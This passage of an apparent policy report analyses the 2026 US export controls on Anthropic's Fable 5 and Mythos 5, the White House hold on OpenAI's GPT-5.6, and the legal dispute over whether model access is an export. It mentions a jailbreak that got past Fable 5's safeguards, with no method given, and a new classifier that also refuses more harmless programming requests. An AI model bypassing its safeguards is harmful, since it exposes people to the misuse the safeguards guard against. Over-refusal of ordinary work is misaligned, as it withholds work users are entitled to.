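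Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it names the models it tested, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Officials publicly gave no comparable evidence in June. If the comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from this technique, because weaker models that stayed on sale could do the same work.

The government still had a reasonable case for acting. If a simple request gets past a safeguard within two days, a cleverer one may get further, and officials had less than a day to judge a warning from a major technology company. That supports a short pause while experts look at the evidence, but it does much less to justify 18 days of controls. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the controls are even harder to defend, because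 the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted them.

Smith's careful statement that officials "got information that led" them to see an urgent risk is consistent with all of this. The public evidence does not show that they were right.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, but two days later Politico reported that work on a deal was under way.

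Some accounts describe the government's reversal as partial and others as complete. They are describing different letters.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), an annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could use the model too, and so could Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model, because Commerce could check a list of organisations but not everyone who might subscribe to Fable 5.

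In the letter of 30 June, Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models everywhere, rather than granting Anthropic a licence. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," Lutnick posted on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The legal reversal was complete after 18 days.

The withdrawal was conditional. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, identifies three commitments by Anthropic in the letter: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick set no criteria for that decision and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. No one has published the exact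 terms of the commitments, so outsiders can't tell what would break them.

Mythos 5 also remained more restricted than the law now required. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American and foreign partners, but it did not explain what would happen if it stopped coordinating.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often, particularly in ordinary programming work. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin. If the company is right that Amazon's technique exposed nothing dangerous, the settlement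 gave its customers more refusals and little extra safety.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Its one public request was that rules for AI releases be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to every frontier developer.

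Customers had no part in these negotiations. Legion LegalTech, a California software firm whose Canadian developers were building its product with Fable 5, filed a federal complaint arguing that the government had no authority to act. This account comes from an investment newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, which is not a strong source for a legal dispute.

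### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Many people suspected that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", Kahn reported.

Officials did little to discourage the suspicion. Two days after the order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted online that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever", Fortune (2026) reported. Another official told Axios, "They screwed us," referring to the company. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", a condition that would be difficult to turn into a written test for releasing software.

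Later events made the suspicion somewhat more plausible. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A second Pentagon designation, under a different statute, was still before an appeals court. The ruling concerned a different department and law, so it proves nothing about the Commerce order, but it does show that the government had acted unlawfully against Anthropic a few months earlier. In September Lutnick said that he now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked". In October Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

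Sacks and an unnamed White House official both said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the restrictions on Anthropic. The government may have restricted Anthropic first because the company had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that when a company talks about its product that way, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

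On 13 June, an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration. This criterion was neutral, and it could soon be tested because OpenAI was about to release such a model.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

An unnamed source told Axios that two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6: the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the office of National Cyber Director Cairncross. OpenAI has confirmed a government request but did not name the offices in its announcement.

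The request had no evident legal force, since Executive Order 14409 does not give anyone the power to delay a release. Lutnick, who did have legal authority and was still using it against Anthropic, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Axios, paraphrasing a source, reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

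Altman told his staff about the plan the same day, according to The Information. OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do, so it had more warning than Anthropic and, more importantly, did not have to cut off any customers.

The only reason the source gave Axios was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results make that plausible. Its top model, Sol, scored about the same as Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had shared in April, on a benchmark that tests how well models exploit software flaws, and it produced only about a third as much text. But OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself.

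Officials had acted against Fable 5 because they thought its safeguards had failed, but they held GPT-5.6 because of its ability alone. Nobody had reported a jailbreak or any other specific fault in it. The hold also covered Terra and Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, although OpenAI described Terra as roughly a match for GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. OpenAI also reported that all three models had improved at hacking tasks, which may be why the hold included the cheaper two.

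About 20 organisations got early access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI did not name them, and it is unclear who chose them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Press reports described a much larger government role. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) said the administration approved customers one by one, on criteria that nobody had explained.

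OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it. The company wrote that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", and that it had agreed only because this looked like the surest way to a broad launch within weeks. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

His forecast of a couple of weeks' delay was accurate. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. The public launch followed on 9 July.

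A White House official disputed the report that the administration had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law, since nothing in the executive order obliged OpenAI to wait. But the statement is hard to believe as an account of what happened, because OpenAI had said publicly that it disliked the delay and had accepted it at the government's request. It also contradicts what an administration official had told Axios less than four weeks earlier, that any model at the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

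### The two cases compared

The intervention over GPT-5.6 weakens the theory that officials acted purely out of hostility to Anthropic, because they had good relations with OpenAI and still intervened as soon as it had a model of similar strength. It doesn't explain why Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI received a request. Timing may explain part of the difference, since officials could ask OpenAI to wait, but Fable 5 was already public when Amazon raised concerns. Officials' relations with the two companies may explain the rest, but the evidence isn't enough to separate these causes.

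Other developers would have struggled to draw lessons from these cases because neither gave them a standard to aim for. Anthropic had put Fable 5 through government testing before the launch and, by its own account, heard no objection, but restrictions forced it to withdraw the model three days after release. OpenAI also showed its model to the government early and still had to wait to release it. In both cases the restrictions ended after CAISI tests and daily or near-daily contact with officials, which suggests that sending engineers to Washington helps.

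Two cases in one month are too few to establish a settled policy, though they can show an inconsistency. Officials were improvising before the August framework existed, and they may have chosen a gentler method for OpenAI because the Anthropic order had gone badly. No one knows what they would have done if OpenAI had refused.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | A letter from the commerce secretary under the Export Control Reform Act, with criminal and civil penalties | None: a request from two White House offices |
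| Stated reason | In the letter, possible use by foreign military intelligence; in conversation, a jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Notice | A phone call with a 90-minute deadline, then an order with immediate effect about four hours after the call | At least two days before the limited preview |
| Criteria | None published | None published |
| Duration | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |
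| Condition for release | Three commitments to the government; Anthropic also added a new classifier | None made public, though CAISI ran more tests first |
| Remedy | An application for a licence; no promise of a hearing or appeal if Commerce restores the controls | No formal procedure; in law OpenAI was free to refuse |

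## Whether export-control law reaches access to an AI model

Smith said that export control was the only regulatory tool the government had. Even if he meant only compulsory tools, he was assuming that Commerce had the power to control access to AI models. That depends on whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it, which no court has decided.

Most of the lawyers who analysed the order had doubts. One part had a fairly firm legal basis, but it concerned Anthropic's own staff rather than its customers.

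### How an is-informed letter works

BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a description of it on a list, with a classification number that determines when an exporter needs a licence. An is-informed letter lets the bureau require a licence without first listing the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that the requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a regulation.

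Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They typically concern particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and broader public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Secrecy does limited harm in such cases, because the exporter knows the product and the buyer, and the letter affects few other people.

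The letter to Anthropic was far broader. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a reposted trade-press article, lists four things for which the company now needed a licence:

- sending either model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

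Just Security's lawyers thought the type of letter was familiar but its breadth unprecedented.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could see which laws Lutnick had relied on. He cited one provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and one provision of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A frontier AI model fits that description well, and lawyers' accounts of the provision mention no limit to particular countries. The difficulty is procedural. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say the same section requires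 before the department identifies a technology as emerging.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later said the order needed no interagency review, S&P Global reported. He may have meant that an interim control can come before the formal process, which would explain the word "interim". But if the members of Congress are right, Commerce skipped the step that makes a technology eligible for control.

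The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, even if BIS hasn't already put the item on a public list. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk.

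Critics object that the order's scope doesn't match this purpose. The regulation concerns spies in a few countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls his citation of the regulation odd and points out that he never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

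Nationality was a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones. The government could argue that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to get around, because a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account in Beijing under their own name and would instead use one in France or Brazil. That is a reasonable argument for a wider ban, but it applies equally to accounts held by Americans, which the order did not restrict. The legal definition of a foreign person also excludes lawful permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully use Fable 5, while a British engineer on a work visa could not.

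### What counts as an export

Both provisions give Commerce power over exports, so even if Lutnick was entitled to use them, he needed to show that giving someone access to a model is an export.

He also needed an item to control. ECRA and the EAR cover commodities, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The design of a missile engine qualifies because it helps someone build the missile. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that the letter didn't identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. They also thought Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

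The simplest kind of export is sending an item abroad. When someone in another country uses Fable 5, their prompt travels to a server, which sends back an answer. The answer crosses a border, but the model's weights stay on the server.

For users inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's essay, Congress appears to have accepted BIS's power to make this rule, but the meaning of "release" is disputed. BIS explained in a 2016 regulation that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

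A Fable 5 customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model.

BIS's own opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of software or computing power was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, foreigners could use software on an American server if they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. API access to a model works in much the same way. The three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June, while it was enforcing an order that seemed to contradict them.

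In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that BIS didn't yet have this power. It's fairly weak evidence, since a bill that has passed one chamber can't change the meaning of a 2018 statute, and legislators sometimes spell out an existing power just to remove doubt. But it shows that the House wasn't confident BIS already had the power.

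The EAR's treatment of ordinary programs also complicates the government's position. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Showing source code to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them the object code is not, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. An AI model's customer gets even less, because they never receive a copy of the program in any form. This comparison only helps people inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

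### The exception for published software

The EAR do not apply to software that is widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review's essay calls this "a plausible out" for Anthropic, because Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. Mythos 5 could hardly qualify, because only a small group of partners had it.

Anthropic would have trouble relying on the exception for published software, because its customers could use Fable 5 but could not get a copy. But if giving someone access to the model releases it to them, then Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to anyone who wanted to subscribe, which sounds a lot like publication. The government would then have to explain why access counts as an export but not as publication.

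### The government's best arguments

Loveless, an export attorney, set out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. If officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't show that access to a model is an export, which is the point in dispute.

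A better argument is that the cloud opinions from 2009 to 2014 dealt with a different kind of service. Customers who rent computing power have to bring their own expertise, whereas customers of Mythos 5 can get it from the model, perhaps including a working attack on someone else's software. BIS could reasonably decide that the opinions don't apply to such a product. But companies had relied on them for years, and BIS gave no public sign of a change before it wrote to Anthropic.

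Another argument rests on distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without anyone copying the weights, so the government could argue that access slowly releases the technology. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* connects the disputed report about a Chinese-linked group to a fear that an adversary might distil Mythos.

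Harvard Law Review's essay responds by comparing model access to object code. If the chance that someone will laboriously reconstruct source code doesn't make providing object code a controlled release, the chance of distillation shouldn't make providing model access one either. One person asking about their own code also can't send enough queries to distil a frontier model. Distillation is a good reason to control customers who send millions of systematic queries, but a poor reason to cut off everyone else.

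Rozenshtein suggested that the controlled technology could be the model's answers, which is probably the strongest theory. An answer might itself count as "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use controlled cyberattack tools. The model plainly delivers its answer to the user, so this theory avoids the problem of release. Instructions for building a controlled device can be an export if a person emails them abroad, and it is not obvious why that should change if a model wrote them.

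But this theory covers much less than the order did. Lutnick restricted two models, and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Most answers from Fable 5 had nothing to do with cyberattacks. And the dangerous answers did not exist yet when he sent the letter, so at most he was restricting potential access to them. BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

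Rozenshtein recognised that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the argument over Amazon's jailbreak.

Whichever theory the government chose, it would need to limit how far that theory reached. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS extended its reasoning, any cloud product that finds software vulnerabilities could face the same treatment. The firm also offered a narrower reading, in which BIS wanted to address these two models' offensive abilities and was not claiming power over AI models in general. That reading would worry other companies less, but the letter did not commit BIS to it.

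### Three people with access to the same model

The strength of the government's claim depends on what a person actually receives. Three invented examples show the difference.

An engineer in Lyon pays for API access and asks Fable 5 to look for bugs in her company's payment software. She receives text from a server and cannot download the model. Under BIS's cloud opinions, she has not received an export, so the government's claim over her use of the model is weak. If the answer includes working attack code, the government has a plausible claim over that one answer under Rozenshtein's theory. Even then, France is not among the countries § 744.22 covers, so officials would need some reason to think the code might reach a military-intelligence service through her.

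**An Indian citizen on a work visa in Seattle** uses the same API in his job at an American software company. Nothing leaves the country, so the government would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code. He gets neither from the model. The government's claim over his use is the weakest of the three, because even giving him the object code of an ordinary program would not be a deemed export. An answer containing attack code might still count as one.

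He may not know he is using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, warned that a company's internal tools or automated agents might send employees' requests to a restricted model. His employer might therefore have to check the nationality of everyone who uses those tools, including contractors.

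**A Canadian researcher at Anthropic** works directly with the weights. The government's claim is fairly strong in this case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Rozenshtein called the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's essay agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. Commerce would not have to stretch the meaning of "export", but it would still have to connect the researcher to military intelligence in one of the listed countries.

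This strong claim was also the least useful one. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights would not affect ordinary users and could keep out the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, while most foreign customers remained cut off. That was sensible policy, but it removed the part of the order that Commerce could best have defended in court. The remaining restriction on foreign customers would have been the hardest part to defend.

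### Whether export control was the only tool

Commerce could have applied export law through a public listing instead of a private letter. One such listing, classification 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created it in January 2025 to cover the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

According to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing that rule and had begun to rescind it, but the rule was still legally in effect a year later. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Many accounts treat the earlier rule as already rescinded by June 2026. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately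 on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's essay dates the rescission to May 2025.

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the federal regulations contained a control on model weights that his department had told its staff not to enforce. A company reading the regulations would have learned little about what the government was going to do. Enforcing the control would have been embarrassing, because Commerce had called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also wouldn't have stopped customers from using Fable 5, because it covered the model's weights, not access to the model.

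BIS could have written a new listing instead. Mayer Brown pointed to a holding category, 0Y521, in which the bureau could publish a control once it had identified the technical features that worried it. Every developer could then have compared its model with the description. Officials had been worried about foreign access to Mythos for weeks, and the controls lasted 18 days, so they had more than an afternoon to draft a listing.

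Outside export law, the best candidate was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main basis for American sanctions. It is a better starting point for a ban on access than the word "export" because it covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment, a limit Congress added to the act, prevents the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

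Executive Order 13873 declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. The order was meant for technology coming into the United States, such as foreign telecoms equipment, and it directs agencies to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries. It would therefore be difficult to use rules under the order to ban exports of an American product to everyone, even in a case about hacking.

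Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that these alternatives were even weaker than the EAR. That gives Smith's claim some support, since export control was probably the best tool officials had if they wanted to force a company to act within hours. But the phrase "only one tool" suggests that export control suited the job, and for ordinary customers it probably didn't. The phrase also makes the secrecy sound unavoidable, although the same body of law gave Commerce a way to publish a control.

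### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, the software firm with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the firm asked the court to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction.

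Legion's main argument is that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, because remote use of a model is not a release under ECRA or the EAR. Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The first argument is especially important because ECRA exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a company can't challenge a decision simply because the department was hasty or explained itself badly.

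One week after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the controls. No ruling or dismissal has been publicly reported since then. The government could argue that the case is moot because there is no longer a live dispute for a court to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct if it is free to start again, and Lutnick expressly kept that option open in his letter of 30 June. Legion is also in a weaker position than Anthropic would be, because Commerce addressed its order to Anthropic, which chose to negotiate.

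Lawyers can give good reasons to doubt the order, but only a court or Congress can settle whether Commerce had the power to issue it, so the legal question may stay open for some time. The Remote Access Security Act would settle only part of it. Mayer Brown described the bill as letting BIS regulate remote access to items already subject to the EAR, which would leave open whether an AI model is such an item.

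### The November rule on remote access to chips

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a public rule about a similar problem. American law restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries' data centres. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for many of those rentals.

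The rule controls the chips, so it doesn't depend on the idea that remote access is itself an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence then. In each case, BIS sets conditions on the use of a physical product that someone has exported or is about to export. The bureau called this "a logical extension of existing controls".

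This is a much safer legal basis than Lutnick had in June. Wiley's lawyers thought the rule narrowed the old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it. If BIS had been confident that access alone was an export, it could have said so and written a simpler rule. Its choice suggests that officials saw no need to rely on the June theory again, but it doesn't prove the theory wrong, because BIS may just have preferred the cautious option.

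The new rule is also far more specific than the letter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount of computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network must add their totals together.

| | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Remote-access rule, 19 November |
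|---|---|---|
| Publication | Private, until Bloomberg obtained it | Federal Register, with public comments until 19 January 2027 |
| What needs a licence | Two named AI models | Advanced chips for certain data centres |
| Whose access it restricts | Every foreign person in the world | Companies based in, or with a parent in, arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
| Threshold | None | 12 million units of processing performance |
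| Exceptions | None at first | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |
| Time to comply | None | 90 days for data centres that already serve these customers |

The rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS is taking comments afterwards, so officials can act quickly and still make their rules public. But writing it took a long time. Commerce had promised in May 2025, 18 months earlier, to replace the Diffusion Rule. Chips are also easier to write rules for, because BIS can measure their performance, whereas experts disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was even after testing it.

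Publishing a rule doesn't make everything clear either. Morrison Foerster's lawyers said BIS had made "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier data-centre arrangements had been legal. It is also unclear who was in charge. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

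The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the 4E091 listing, which was the published control on model weights. That control ended on 19 November, and the new rule does not replace it. To restrict another frontier model under export law, Commerce would have to write a new listing or send another private letter.

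## How officials defended the approach and what Congress asked

The Commerce Department gave no public explanation when it restricted Anthropic's models. Members of Congress asked for one in a letter on 18 June and again at a hearing on 14 July, where a senior official had to answer on the record.

### The letter from four House members

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions. All four had worked on AI or represented people who did, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Democrat Sam Liccardo's district includes much of Silicon Valley, and Ted Lieu leads a Democratic commission on AI. Republican Jay Obernolte had just released his own package of AI regulations, and fellow Republican Scott Franklin served on a House AI task force in 2024.

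In the letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the lawmakers asked what "principled distinctions, if any" Commerce was drawing among advanced models, but did not say the order was wrong. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones still in public use, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated them all against the same standard. If Commerce had not checked the other models and they did have the capability, it had restricted one company for something its rivals' models could also do.

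The members asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a briefing or a classified roundtable. There is no public sign that Lutnick answered, but on that day he wrote to Anthropic to let some organisations use Mythos 5 again.

In that letter, he said Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, Axios reported. Diversion means an exported product reaches someone the government did not want to have it. When he lifted the controls four days later, Lutnick cited another evaluation of these risks in a post that Fox Business quoted. Commerce did not publish either evaluation.

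Other members complained publicly. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called the federal approach "haphazard", according to ARLnow's *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled* (2026).

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a hearing on his bureau's budget five days after *Fortune* published the Smith interview. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler asked Congress to raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million. The statement did not mention Anthropic or any control on AI models, although the controls had ended only two weeks before.

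Members of Congress raised the subject themselves. Kessler's answers are better evidence than the anonymous briefings that supplied most of the government's side in June, because he spoke publicly under his own name, and knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime. But he was defending his own bureau while asking for money, and the press reported only short extracts.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, although three officials had already told Cai and Haslett (2026) about Jassy's warning for their Politico article, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of how risky it was to let the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). Both accounts could be true,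 since a call could have led officials to evaluate the model.

Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He added that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". In the reported exchanges, he did not say what CAISI had concluded, or whether it had reached a conclusion before Lutnick signed the letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers thought Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. There may be a classified assessment that supports the order, but outsiders have only Kessler's word that officials made a judgement and cannot check whether it was a good one.

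In June, an unnamed senior official had given Fox Business a different emphasis, blaming the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Other developers should work on their safeguards if the model's risks prompted the controls, but good safeguards may not be enough if the company's attitude was the reason.

Kessler also explained why the order had needed no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter. The three departments therefore had no formal say in the decision to cut off every foreigner from Mythos 5, although they would have reviewed an application from Anthropic to let a single French bank use it.

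Other parts of government took part informally, including the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office and, officials said, the NSA. A formal review would also have recorded which departments agreed and on what evidence.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, made the criticism closest to Smith's. He said in his opening statement that officials increasingly made major policy by writing privately to one company at a time, instead of issuing open rules that treat every company alike. Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

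Kessler told Self he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A bad rule can indeed make a country less safe, but his prepared statement praised a rule that BIS had written for a whole industry. The Connected Vehicles Rule bans foreign adversaries' software from American passenger cars starting with model year 2027, and their connected hardware starting with model year 2030. Kessler wrote that enforcing it "has already made Americans safer" and that BIS would consider similar regimes for other sectors. He evidently thinks some published rules improve security, but in the reported answers he doesn't explain why frontier models should be different.

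Kessler called the Anthropic restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. When a member asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen." Three weeks later, the White House decided to keep its new framework secret.

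The four House members therefore got a few of their answers indirectly, and some not at all.

| What the House members asked | What the administration has said publicly |
|---|---|
| Which laws did Commerce rely on? | Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter, which Bloomberg published |
| Did it follow the interagency and public notice process? | Kessler: there was no interagency review and none was required |
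| What evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, and who evaluated it? | No evidence; Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses models |
| Do other models have the same capability? | No published comparison |
| Did officials first ask Anthropic to act, and give it the facts? | Officials say they asked; Anthropic says it got no details of the threat |
| What criteria would end the controls? | None, though Lutnick cited an evaluation of diversion risks and Anthropic's commitments |
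| Will other developers get such letters, or will Commerce write a general rule? | Kessler said BIS had tools it could use, and expected public rules |

### The case for discretion

No official has set out a full argument for deciding case by case, but the events of June suggest what it would be.

The most obvious reason for this approach is speed. Cai and Haslett described a "frantic 24-hour effort" by senior officials before the order, whereas Commerce took 18 months to replace the Biden administration's rule on AI chips. Anyone who learns of a jailbreak can post it online, and a government that had to finish a public consultation first would act long after attackers did. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told The Information in October that Americans could count on this president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says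 export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

It is also hard to write a threshold for a danger that nobody has seen yet. The problem in June was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers found after the product went on sale. A rule based only on a model's abilities would not have covered it. A developer could have met every written test on launch day and still had a serious problem by the end of the week.

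Officials may also be unable to give their reasons. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that foreign spies were using a jailbreak, explaining the order would warn the spies that someone was reading their messages. Semafor's unconfirmed report about a Chinese-linked group might describe such a case.

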